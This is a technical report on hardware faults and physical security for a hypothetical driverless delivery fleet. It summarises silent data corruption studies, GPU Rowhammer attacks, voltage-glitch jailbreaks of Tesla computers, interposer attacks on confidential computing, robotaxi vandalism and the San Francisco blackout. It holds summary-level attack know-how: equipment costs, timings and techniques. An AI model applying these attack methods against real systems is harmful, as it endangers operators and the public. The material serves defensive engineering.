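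Between 57 and 76 percent of the runs ended with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 1 percent of normal. Faults active in up to 1 percent of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but harm appeared at 5 percent and above. With 16-bit numbers and a fault active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5 percent of runs reached 192 or more.

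Altenbernd and colleagues also found that the effect depended on how often faults occurred. They flipped bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions while training small models on one GPU. In their first experiment, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. For one damaging type of flip, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 with faults in 1 of every 1,000 steps, the same as without faults. It rose to 4.33 with faults in 1 of every 100 steps, 4.77 with faults in 1 of every 10, and 7.38 with faults in every step.

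Both injection studies chose error rates that would cause problems and tested models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the largest ones in use. Their results are better evidence of how errors spread than of how often errors would ruin a model in practical use.

The number format changes what a failure looks like. These are the results for the smaller GPT-2 model:

| Number format | Training finished, but quality changed | Training crashed |
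|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (FP16) | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call the 8-bit format the most resilient because models that don't crash stay close to normal, although it also leads to the most crashes. That may be a good tradeoff in training, where a crash is visible and the operator can restart from a saved copy, but it would be a bad one for a perception model in a moving vehicle.

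### Which errors persist

A transient hardware fault may have a lasting effect on a model in training. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected transient errors into each main part of two small language models. Errors in most of the forward pass caused a large jump in loss that faded as training went on. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model draws on, left the largest change at the end. They hardly moved the loss at first, so a check for sudden jumps alone would miss them.

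Permanent faults give the model less chance to recover. In *LLM-PRISM*, the weights moved further and further from those of a fault-free run after a permanent fault began, though very little at the lowest error rates. In some runs, the loss looked normal throughout. Models with nearly normal perplexity did measurably worse on two language tests, so perplexity alone was not enough to show that a model was undamaged. An experiment that injects one fault and waits for recovery would not show this slow damage.

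The studies disagree about whether the forward or backward pass of training is more sensitive to errors. Altenbernd and colleagues found the backward pass far more sensitive. Tyagi and colleagues found the highest crash rates, around 60 percent, for errors in forward results and in the gradients that pass between layers, while errors in the weights' own gradients had little effect. The results differ partly because Tyagi and colleagues averaged the weight gradients across 16 GPUs, which cut one faulty GPU's contribution to a sixteenth, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU. Averaging does not explain the difference in the forward pass, where the type of injected error may matter, since the H100 patterns often corrupted whole groups of values.

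### Rowhammer on graphics processors

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gave the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. The attack caused only eight bit flips, but one of them, in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 80.26 percent to 0.02 percent. The often-quoted drop of "up to 80%" is in percentage points. Accuracy fell below 0.2 percent in four other classifiers, while flips in fraction bits lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

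These are the worst results of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. An average of eight attempts was enough to destroy more than 99 percent of a model's accuracy, so the attack depended little on luck. It worked only if the attacker's program shared the card's memory with the model and error correction was off. The tests found no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

Two of the four attacks that followed in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, take over the host computer if its IOMMU is off. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, and Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that it is off by default. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports a takeover even with the IOMMU on. TechRadar reports that GeForge also caused 1,171 bit flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060.

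The fourth attack undermines the main defence. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the number of flips on the same model of card with error correction off:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

GPUThor also works on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000, and it caused more than 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A5000. Error correction, which Nvidia had recommended, stopped the earlier attacks, but GPUThor still caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour with it on. Each error disables the card until a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system, so a repeated attack could cut the card's availability to about 75 percent. The researchers also obtained administrator rights on the host with error correction on. They informed Nvidia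 in April 2026 and, at its request, kept the findings confidential until late August.

According to TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, Nvidia has so far seen no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory, and the researchers have seen none on HBM or GDDR7. This is only mildly reassuring, because the number of flips on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in roughly a year with no change to the card.

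Keeping strangers' programs off the card is a more dependable precaution. The *GPUHammer* paper describes two Nvidia settings that prevent its attack on other users' data. One divides the card's memory between users, and the other gives each user a whole card. But TNW points out that a card with a single user is still exposed if that user runs untrusted code.

The delivery company's vehicles should run only software the company has signed, so it is probably more exposed on its rented servers. If somebody altered the perception model there before the company signed it, the next update would install the altered model on all 100 vehicles. The company should therefore test the exact file it is about to sign.

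### What this means for vehicles and robots

A deployed perception model no longer learns, so how long an error lasts depends on where it occurs. A vehicle that travels at 25 miles an hour and takes ten images a second moves about 1.1 metres between images, and tracking software can often compensate for one bad image. A flipped bit in a stored weight could spoil all 360,000 images in a ten-hour day, and a defective circuit would remain after a restart.

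Of the models in these experiments, the *GPUHammer* classifiers are the closest to a vehicle's perception model, because they were processing images rather than being trained. Robots that plan with language models may be vulnerable too. Altenbernd and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues which found that trained language models tolerate random bit flips less well than researchers had assumed, and that larger models are no more tolerant than smaller ones.

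None of these experiments measured whether a vehicle braked or where a robot arm moved. Lidar may compensate for a bad camera result, but an error in the controller can reach the brakes directly. Hsiao and colleagues (2024), cited by Ma, Pei and colleagues, used autonomous drones to argue for tracing silent errors through the whole system. For the delivery fleet, this means injecting faults into the planner and controller as well as the perception model, and counting wrong braking decisions.

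### Checks and what they cost

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it and the hardware flips it back. If two flip, the hardware raises an alarm but cannot repair them. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes a good bit and reports no error. In tests of the A6000, *GPUHammer* found that error correction took 6.5 percent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. Error correction is still worth having despite GPUThor, because it corrects ordinary single flips and the card counts the corrections, so a sudden rise in the count is a useful warning.

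Error-correcting memory does not protect calculations. If the processor computes 0.75 instead of 0.5, the memory stores 0.75 with perfectly valid check bits.

Checksummed matrix multiplication covers some of that gap. Suppose the processor multiplies two small matrices:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix A, row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matrix A, row 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Matrix B, row 1 | 5 | 6 |
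| Matrix B, row 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Product, row 1 | 19 | 22 |
| Product, row 2 | 43 | 50 |

The columns of the product add up to 62 and 72. The processor can also get these totals by adding up the columns of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplying those by B. If an error turns the 22 into 23, the second column adds up to 73 instead of 72 and the check fails.

With low-precision numbers, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. The check therefore needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance can go undetected. The check also doesn't cover the many operations in a neural network that are not matrix multiplications. When Ma, Pei and colleagues tried it on their defective machines, it did not reliably detect the errors. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the faults were in other parts of the processor.

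A simpler protection is to limit activation values, the intermediate results inside a network. If normal values never exceed 50, the software can replace anything larger with 50, so a fault that produces 32,768 does much less damage. This takes little more than one comparison per value, but it doesn't catch errors within the normal range, such as 0.5 turning into 1. Engineers have to choose the limit carefully, because an unusual scene might produce large values without any fault.

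Duplicate execution runs the same calculation twice and compares the answers. It covers every kind of operation but roughly doubles the computation. Two runs on one processor expose transient faults, but a permanent fault may give the same wrong answer both times, so the second run should use a different processor. Even then, the comparison won't reveal mistakes in the model, because both copies share them. A company that can't duplicate everything could start with the small programs that command a vehicle's brakes.

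Ma, Pei and colleagues suggest using one spare machine to repeat the work of a different machine at each training step. With 100 machines, this adds about 1 percent to the hardware but checks each machine only once every 100 steps. A machine that makes errors in 1 percent of its steps would go undetected for 10,000 steps on average.

Other methods check for signs of corruption during training. Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of the weight updates and repeat the last step if the size changes abruptly. TrainSDC repeats the query and key calculations, compares signal sizes between machines, and multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass. This sets more of their exponent bits to 1, so a bit flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than enlarge it. The software undoes the scaling before updating the weights.

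Xia and colleagues compared these methods with ATTNChecker, which uses checksums on part of the model, and LLMFT, a trained error detector. The table gives their results for a model with about a billion weights when each fault corrupted either 10 or 100,000 values.

| Protection | Slowdown | Rise in perplexity, 10 values | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.04 | Training failed |
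| ATTNChecker | 7.65% | 4.07 | 25.4 |
| LLMFT | 13.5% | 3.86 | 22.2 |
| Monitoring update size | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | None | 0.17 |

Altenbernd and colleagues measured a slowdown of only about 1 percent for their own method, so overheads evidently depend a great deal on the set-up. On a second model, TrainSDC's slowdown was 6.76 percent and ATTNChecker's was 36.7 percent. Xia and colleagues also chose the faults and ran their competitors' methods themselves, which tends to favour their own method.

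TrainSDC's comparison of signal sizes is weak on its own. In a separate test with 10 corrupted values, it caught 17 of 48 faults on one model and 7 of 48 on the other. Both research groups switched the faults off before repeating a step, so the second attempt always succeeded. A machine with a permanent defect might repeat the error.

### From a FIT rate to a defective computer

Suppose each delivery vehicle's computer has a rate of 1,000 FIT, or 1,000 per billion hours, for errors that none of its checks detect. Over the fleet's 365,000 hours a year, the company should expect

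365,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.37 errors a year,

or about one every 2.7 years. If fault injection shows that 1 error in 50 changes what a vehicle does, the fleet would have one such error in about 137 years.

The figure of 1,000 FIT is invented, but Meta's report allows a rough comparison. Six interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs come to roughly 290 FIT per GPU, if all the GPUs ran throughout. The rate in a van could be higher, because this estimate counts only the corruption that Meta identified, and a data centre is cooler and steadier than a van.

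The average error rate works well for radiation, which can strike any vehicle at any time, but it is misleading for defects. If one of the 100 computers has a defect that causes a silent error every ten hours, that vehicle alone will have 365 errors a year, a thousand times the figure for the whole fleet. Screening the computers for such defects would prevent far more errors than lowering the average rate across the fleet.

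Operators screen a fleet by running calculations with known answers and comparing the results with those answers. The cloud provider in the 2025 study screened each machine with stress tests and a small training job after installing it and whenever a customer returned it. Some of the defective machines passed at first and began to fail only after training work, so one test at delivery is not enough.

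The delivery vehicles are idle for up to 14 hours a day, so the company could test their computers in the depot. A half-hour test has only a 5 percent chance of catching a computer that makes an error every ten hours. Catching it with one such test a night would take about 20 nights on average, and the vehicle would make about one silent error on each working day in between. A ten-hour test would have a 63 percent chance of catching the defect on the first night. Both probabilities assume that the defect shows up as often in the depot as on the road, so the test should run the actual driving software at full load, with the computer as hot as it gets on a summer afternoon.

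## Protecting equipment from tampering and physical damage

Driverless delivery vehicles stop unattended on public streets, where somebody can open, alter or steal a vehicle's computer a few hours after it passes its depot test. A robot on a pavement or a camera on a pole is just as exposed. A server in a rented rack is behind a locked door, but the customer renting the rack doesn't control who goes in.

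### Who can touch the machine

Opponents differ in how long they have with the equipment, what they know and what they can spend:

| Opponent | Access and time | Skill and budget | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry passer-by | Minutes, in public | None needed | Stop or wreck the vehicle |
| Thief | Minutes at the kerb, then as long as they like with what they take | Hand tools | Sell the parcels or the computer |
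| Hobbyist or rival with a bought or stolen computer | Months, in private | Electronics skills, perhaps $1,000 | Unlock features, copy the perception model, extract keys |
| Technician at a depot or data centre | A few minutes at a time, but often | Training and inside knowledge | Extract keys, install altered software |
| Intelligence service | Whatever it can arrange | Specialists and a laboratory | Any of these, without being noticed |

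A copied perception model is useful to attackers as well as the company's competitors. Anyone who has it can design altered signs against the fleet's own model, which works better than designing them against a public one. All 100 vehicles carry the same model, so an attacker needs to steal only one vehicle's computer to target the whole fleet.

### Locks, seals and enclosures

A lock only delays an attacker. If the lock protecting a delivery vehicle's computer holds for 3 minutes and staff need 12 minutes to respond to an alarm, they will arrive too late to protect the computer. The delivery company can lengthen the delay by mounting the computer deep inside the vehicle, and can reduce the time that attackers have access to its vehicles by keeping idle ones in a fenced depot.

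A tamper-evident seal shows that somebody has opened the case, but not what they did inside, and it only works if staff inspect it and can tell a real seal from a copy. A tamper-responding enclosure erases the secret keys when its sensors detect an opening. This protects the keys even if nobody is watching, but a false alarm erases them too. The sensors have to run continuously, which comes to 876,000 hours a year for 100 vehicles. At one false alarm per 100,000 hours, about nine vehicles a year would lose their secret keys without any tampering.

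FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for modules that store and use encryption keys, provides a scale for this kind of protection. In outline, its four levels require:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | An opaque case, with seals, coatings or locks that reveal tampering |
| 3 | A strong case that erases keys when somebody opens a cover, plus testing or protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |
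| 4 | Sensors that detect entry from any direction and trigger immediate erasure, plus active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against induced faults |

A certificate covers only the module, so a vehicle can have a Level 3 key module next to a driving computer with no physical protection. Level 3 seems a sensible minimum for protecting cryptographic keys in a vehicle parked on the street, because Level 2 depends on somebody noticing a broken seal before the attacker uses the stolen keys.

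### Keys, start-up checks and updates

A hardware-held key stays inside a chip that uses it to sign messages without revealing it. A valid signature proves that the chip signed the message, but the message may still be malicious, because an intruder who controls the vehicle's computer can make the chip sign any message.

In verified start-up, fixed code in the processor checks the signature on the first program before running it, that program checks the next, and so on up to the driving software. These checks prove that the vehicle started with approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has altered it in memory since.

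The company signs each update with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the vehicles check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker gains nothing by extracting the public key from a vehicle. The signature proves that the company approved exactly this file, but not that the file was sound when the company signed it.

An old update keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw. Vehicles can prevent this by keeping a counter that only goes up and refusing any version below it. PCs use similar counters to stop people from restoring old security data. *Hello Again* (2026) describes how researchers with physical access exploited weaknesses in the way both Intel and AMD systems use these counters. The attack on AMD systems works even if the memory chip holding the counter has no flaw itself.

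### Encrypted memory and remote attestation

Keys and models also have to be in memory while a program uses them. Some processors therefore encrypt everything they send to the memory chips. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that this protects against passive attacks, such as removing the memory and reading it elsewhere. It doesn't necessarily protect against a device that sits between the processor and the memory while the machine is running.

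Server processors combine memory encryption with isolation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the server's administrator should not be able to read. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing. It could let the delivery company run its perception model on a rented server without revealing the model to the server's owner.

Remote attestation lets a customer check such a server from a distance. The processor signs a report of the software it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. A valid signature proves that the report was signed with a genuine processor's key. As *Proof of Cloud* points out, it doesn't show where the processor is, so a dishonest operator can produce a valid report from a machine on their own workbench. If somebody extracts the key, the signature no longer proves anything.

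### Fault attacks on vehicle computers in 2023

In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) attacked the computer that runs a Tesla's screen and connectivity. In 2014, Tesla's systems had hardcoded passwords and no signed code, but by 2023 the company had a full chain of start-up checks, which the researchers called a good example for others. They bypassed this protection by briefly disturbing the processor's supply voltage at the moment of a check, which made the processor accept their software.

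Researchers extracted the credentials that identify a Tesla to the company's servers, as well as the keys to the owner's encrypted data. They also switched on heated rear seats that Tesla sold as a paid extra. No software update can fix the weakness they exploited, although Tesla had by then started requiring a signature for changes to the seat-heater setting.

It is less clear how long the attack lasts. Black Hat's *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (2023), the conference's summary of the talk, describes changes that survive restarts and updates. The researchers' slides say the attacker must repeat the attack at every start, though changed settings remain. Tesla told the researchers it was relieved that a single attack did not give lasting control.

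Later that year, members of the team applied the same kind of attack to the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driving assistant. According to Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they gained full control of the system and extracted code, user data and a key unique to that computer. Notebookcheck put the cost of their tools at 600 euros.

These were laboratory attacks by specialists with plenty of time, so they fit the third row of the table of opponents much better than the first. The researchers also had to handle the car's electronics directly in both attacks. Chip makers have responded to this kind of attack. Intel (2026), for example, lists a circuit for detecting induced faults among its security features. Below Level 3, FIPS 140-3 requires no protection against abnormal voltage.

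Stronger protection also hinders people who have a good reason to look inside the equipment. The Autopilot team noted that Tesla's security also keeps crash investigators from accessing camera recordings that could help them. The delivery company could avoid this by giving investigators a controlled way to read recorded data without unlocking the driving software.

### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

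In 2025, three attacks showed that someone with a modest budget and brief access to a server could defeat confidential computing. Each used an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and the memory.

| Attack | Access needed | Reported cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Motherboard of an Intel or AMD server with older DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros | Protected memory, which the attacker could also alter on Intel machines |
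| WireTap | Intel server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key used for attestation |
| TEE.fail | Intel or AMD server with newer DDR5 memory, plus control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel, a program's signing keys on AMD |

The cost figures come from KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; and *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026). They cover equipment but not the months of expert work needed to develop an attack. Earlier work priced the equipment for watching memory traffic at about $170,000, so the fall in price matters more than the exact figures. Once developed, the attacks are also quick. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* gives 45 minutes as the time to extract the WireTap key, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure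 Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

All three exploit the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn to recognise values without breaking the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an earlier Intel design for PCs resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel told them that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

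With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestation reports for any machine. They also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model with no protection while the attestation checks still passed, so a customer of such a service could not have noticed.

The chip makers do not regard these results as flaws. Intel describes the first two attacks as outside the protection its memory encryption offers, cites a 2021 publication that already said so, and does not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*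 (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigation. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers a fix for a different attack that also needs physical access.

The chip makers' position is consistent, but it is a problem for customers who bought confidential computing so they wouldn't have to trust whoever runs the server. Chuang and colleagues found, for example, blockchain services that let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as it passed attestation. The delivery company can't count on these protections in its vehicles either, because the chip makers' exclusion covers vehicles on public streets.

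Some services now check where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* proposes matching the processor's report with a second one signed by the cloud provider, and other services accept only processors on a list of machines known to be in secure buildings. This improves security because a hobbyist can't easily get into a guarded data centre. But KU Leuven lists maintenance staff as one possible route for an attack that leaves no trace, so the customer still has to trust the provider's employees.

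Guarding the building doesn't stop every attack on these keys either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

### Vandalism and blocked vehicles

Most recorded attacks on driverless vehicles have needed no technical skill. On 8 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles over immigration raids, people set fire to at least five Waymo vehicles, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025). The batteries burned at over 1,000 degrees Celsius and gave off toxic gas. KTLA reported that fire crews had to let the cars burn, and estimated the loss at $750,000 to $1 million by multiplying analysts' figure for the price of one car by five.

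A Waymo spokesman told Fortune (2025) that the passengers had already got out and nobody was hurt. Waymo then withdrew its vehicles from downtown. Placement was the only protection on the list that could have helped, because seals and start-up checks don't stop fires. Investigators were looking into whether protesters had used the app to order cars to the scene. The delivery company should therefore be able to refuse orders in an area as well as move its vehicles out of it.

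Other attacks exploit the vehicle's caution. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco spent about six minutes punching the windows of a Waymo with three people inside, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The car would not drive with him so close, and support staff told the passengers that there was no override. It left when he stepped away, and the police arrived later. Letting the car push past people would be dangerous in ordinary traffic. The delivery vehicles carry no passengers, so they can wait, lock the cargo door and call for help.

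There does not seem to be an official count of such attacks. What is available is a mixture of court cases, police statements and press reports, which favour dramatic incidents and those that end in an arrest. They also show how much one person can distort a total:

- The SF District Attorney charged one man with vandalising Waymo vehicles on 17 occasions in three days in June 2024, all recorded by the vehicles' cameras. He pleaded not guilty.
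- In Denver, police attribute about 30 eggings since September 2026 to one man, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

This weakens the case for treating petty vandalism as a random fault with a steady rate. If one man caused 30 of the delivery fleet's 40 incidents this year, his arrest could cut next year's count to 10.

It is also hard to decide which incidents to count. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's *DA Hochman Announces Charges in the Attempted Murders* (2025) describes charges against a man accused of shooting and injuring two teenagers in a Waymo, but the shooting may have had nothing to do with the car being driverless. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo caught fire in July 2026 after driving over a firework. The wreck might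 look much like the result of arson.

### Walking robots that share a key

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* summarises research on commercial walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Several models, including the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid, had encryption keys written into their software and a weak check on who was connecting. An attacker within radio range could take full control of a robot without touching it, and the attack could then spread from that robot to others nearby.

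Researchers also found that an older model, the Go1, had an undocumented remote-access service that could expose live camera pictures. The G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator.

Recorded Future has a reason to stress the danger because it sells monitoring for this kind of weakness, and the takeovers it describes are demonstrations by researchers. But the problem with built-in keys doesn't depend on its judgement, because anyone who takes apart one robot can extract a key that every robot shares. Stronger cases on the other robots wouldn't keep that key secret.

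### One key or 100

The delivery company faces the same choice for the secret key that authenticates messages between its vehicles and its servers. If all 100 vehicles share one key, somebody who extracts it from a stolen computer can impersonate any vehicle, and perhaps send false commands to all of them. Giving each vehicle its own key would limit that person to impersonating one vehicle.

Suppose giving each vehicle its own key takes a $15 chip and $20 of staff time. For a fleet of 100 vehicles, that costs $3,500, or $700 a year over five years. Running the system that issues and cancels keys costs another $10,000 a year, for a total of $10,700 a year.

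If an attacker extracts the shared key, each vehicle has to return to the depot for a new one, which costs $300 in lost service and $100 in labour. The company can't safely send the new key over the network, because an attacker with the old one could pose as a vehicle and receive it.

| Cost of one extraction | Shared key | Individual keys |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing keys | $40,000 | $400 |
| Ten days out of service, if the attacker disrupts every vehicle the key opens | $300,000 | $3,000 |

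Counting only the replacement of keys, individual keys save $39,600 per extraction, so they pay for themselves if they prevent one fleet-wide replacement every 3.7 years. A company that expects extractions less often than that might reasonably hesitate to use them. If an extraction also causes ten days of disruption, the saving rises to $336,600, and individual keys break even at one extraction in about 31 years. Neither figure includes the cost of an injury. The calculation does not require an estimate of how likely an attack is, which would depend on the type of key, because a key that opens 100 vehicles will attract more effort than a key that opens one.

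Most of the cost is the yearly $10,000, which would hardly change if the fleet doubled, so individual keys are an even better choice for larger fleets. But the company would have to generate each key separately. If every vehicle calculated its own key from a master secret stored on board, an attacker who extracted that secret from one vehicle could still compromise all 100. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on a blockchain network called Secret, whose machines all held the same master key. They obtained the key by attacking a single machine, which gave them access to the confidential data of the whole network.

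Giving each vehicle its own key limits the damage only if the company cancels a stolen key quickly. The company should cancel a vehicle's key as soon as the computer goes missing or a seal is found broken, and each key should give access only to that vehicle's records on the servers. An attacker who has worked out how to open one computer can use the same method on others, but must steal each one first.

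## Keeping a service running when power, networks or data centres fail

Most of a delivery service needs electricity and a network connection, including the server that cancels a stolen vehicle's key. The company doesn't own the substation or the mobile masts and can't repair them, so it needs to know in advance what its vehicles will do if these fail.

### Tracing what the service depends on

Engineers can follow one delivery from order to doorstep and write down everything it uses outside the vehicle. They then ask what each of those things depends on, until they reach something the company doesn't control. For the delivery fleet, the list might start like this:

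| Dependency | What the fleet loses without it | How to test the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Depot charging, traffic signals, and mobile masts once their backup batteries run out | Switch off the depot's supply for an evening |
| Traffic signals | The usual rule for who goes first | Send several vehicles to a dark junction on a closed track |
| Mobile network | Remote help, new orders, cancelled keys | Block the connection in the middle of a delivery |
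| Remote staff | Answers to the vehicles' requests | Have staff stop answering during a simulated surge |
| Cloud region | Dispatch, maps, updates | Cut off the main region and switch to another |

The dependencies can fail together. If the company relies on remote staff to help vehicles through junctions when a blackout turns off the traffic signals, it assumes that the mobile network will survive the same blackout. The tests should therefore also remove dependencies together, in the combinations that one cause could produce.

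Slow responses from remote staff need to be tested separately from lost connections. A vehicle can detect a dead connection within seconds and park, but it may wait if the connection works and its request is at the back of a long queue. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that several companies design their vehicles to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. The length of that time limit can matter a great deal when hundreds of vehicles need help at once.

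### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. The best evidence about what happened to Waymo's robotaxis comes from two filings with California's utilities regulator, one by Waymo (2026) and the other by the city's transport agency, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

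| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo vehicles cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning vehicles to depots because its own facilities have power cuts |
| About 5:00 pm | Vehicles' requests for human confirmation rise well above the usual volume |
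| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of incidents involving driverless vehicles |

Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a vehicle sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many vehicles sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some vehicles waited at the junctions.

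Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This figure counts stops, and one vehicle could stop several times, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis. The figure also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so dividing it by 7,000 wouldn't give the failure rate at dark signals. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. Waymo reported 62 manual retrievals to KQED, which is consistent with the remaining 4 percent.

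The city lacks data on how long each stop lasted, but its own records show that some were serious. A disabled Waymo vehicle held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers this an undercount because staff had more urgent work than filing reports. It also concedes that the vehicles' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's.

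Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had interrupted mobile service and cut the vehicles off from remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's account instead blames the backlog and does not mention a network failure. The backlog can't explain everything either, since the vehicle at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An answer from remote staff does not help a vehicle much if another one is stuck in front of it.

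Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo could not help so many vehicles at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having problems. The timeline mostly supports him, because Waymo kept taking passengers for almost an hour after requests surged. But the city received the most reports after the suspension, so suspending earlier might not have been enough. Vehicles are still on the streets when the ride service ends, and they may have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out to reach a depot.

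Waymo calls the blackout a "novel challenge" and told the regulator that it raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking should address. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety agency, told Axios that the blackout was not an edge case, because California loses power all the time. She seems to have the better argument about whether a blackout was foreseeable, but it is harder to predict how many vehicles will need help during one.

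### How a queue can stop a fleet

The number of remote staff that a fleet keeps busy is

number of vehicles × requests per vehicle per minute × minutes per request.

If each of the 100 delivery vehicles needs one minute of help per hour, together they keep 100 × 1/60 = 1.7 people busy on average. With four people on duty, only about one request in ten would have to wait if requests arrive at random. The company could reasonably consider this generous.

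Now suppose a blackout makes each of the 100 vehicles need one minute of help after every four minutes of driving. Meeting that demand would take 100 × 1/5 = 20 people, but only four are on duty, and together they can answer four requests a minute. If the vehicles take turns, each gets help once every 25 minutes. It drives for four of those minutes, gets help for one and waits for the other 20. At any moment, 16 vehicles are driving, four are getting help and 80 are stopped in the queue, some of them in the middle of a junction.

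Calling in four more people would still leave 60 vehicles waiting. The company could do more by reducing the number of requests for help. If the vehicles handled nine out of ten dark junctions without human help, the remaining requests would occupy two people. The requests would also occupy two people if 90 vehicles parked and ten kept working, but the 90 would need to find places to park without help.

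Public figures allow a rough comparison with Waymo. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If a request takes a minute, they can help each vehicle about once every 43 minutes. That may be enough on a normal day, but if 400 vehicles in one blacked-out city each needed help for one minute in five, they would occupy 80 agents, more than the whole company had on duty.

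The length and frequency of requests in this comparison are guesses, so the real numbers could be better or worse. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to answer. A regulator can't judge whether 70 agents are enough without that figure.

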